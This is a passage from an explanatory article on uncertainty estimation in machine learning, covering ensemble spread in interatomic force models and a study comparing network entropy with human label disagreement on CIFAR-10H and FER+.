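Rescaling would not have fixed the other problems they found. For aluminium at a temperature above the training range, the forces with the largest spread had only slightly larger errors than the rest, so picking cases at random would have worked about as well as picking them by spread. For water, some predictions had a spread of zero but were wrong, and rescaling leaves a spread of zero unchanged.

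In one small example, they trained networks on ten points from a known energy curve for two atoms. At long distances, networks with tanh or sigmoid activations underestimated the energy, while networks with ReLU overestimated it. The members of each ensemble erred in similar ways, so the spread understated the error. Comparing the tanh and ReLU ensembles would have shown that at least one was wrong. Randomly mixing activation functions within each network increased the spread at long distances.

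### Human labels as an outside reference

Researchers can ask many people to label the same image and compare their disagreement with the model's uncertainty. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, did this with eight pretrained networks from three architecture families. Their datasets were FER+, which has up to ten votes on the emotion in each face photograph, and CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 votes on each CIFAR-10 test image.

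The rank correlation between a single network's entropy and the entropy of the human votes was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropies of all eight networks raised the correlation to 0.36 on CIFAR-10H and 0.57 on FER+. Disagreement among the networks' chosen labels had a lower correlation than that average, at 0.32 and 0.42. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images, all eight networks chose the same label while the human voters were divided.

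Those last two figures are less alarming than they sound, because a single dissenting vote is enough for an image to count as divided. If 51 people each had a 2% chance of pressing the wrong button, 64% of perfectly clear images would have a divided vote, which is the share that Singh and Pakrashi found on CIFAR-10H. Slips can't explain all the dissent, since the dissenters tended to confuse similar classes, such as cats with dogs. But slips do make the share of divided images a poor measure of ambiguity. The correlations are less affected, although random slips and small numbers of votes would lower them too.

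Whether the networks should be as divided as the voters also depends on the question. Of the 5,044 CIFAR-10H images on which the networks agreed and people didn't, most of the networks were wrong on only eight. If the aim is to identify what is in the photograph, their confidence was justified. With facial expressions, the reference label is a majority vote, so a divided vote is direct evidence that another person might give a different answer. The networks couldn't easily learn how much people's answers vary, because they trained on one label per image.

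Singh and Pakrashi didn't test deep ensembles or MC dropout. Human votes are also a better reference for noise in the data than for epistemic uncertainty. A good epistemic estimate should be high for a clear photograph of an animal that was missing from the training data, even if people all recognise it.
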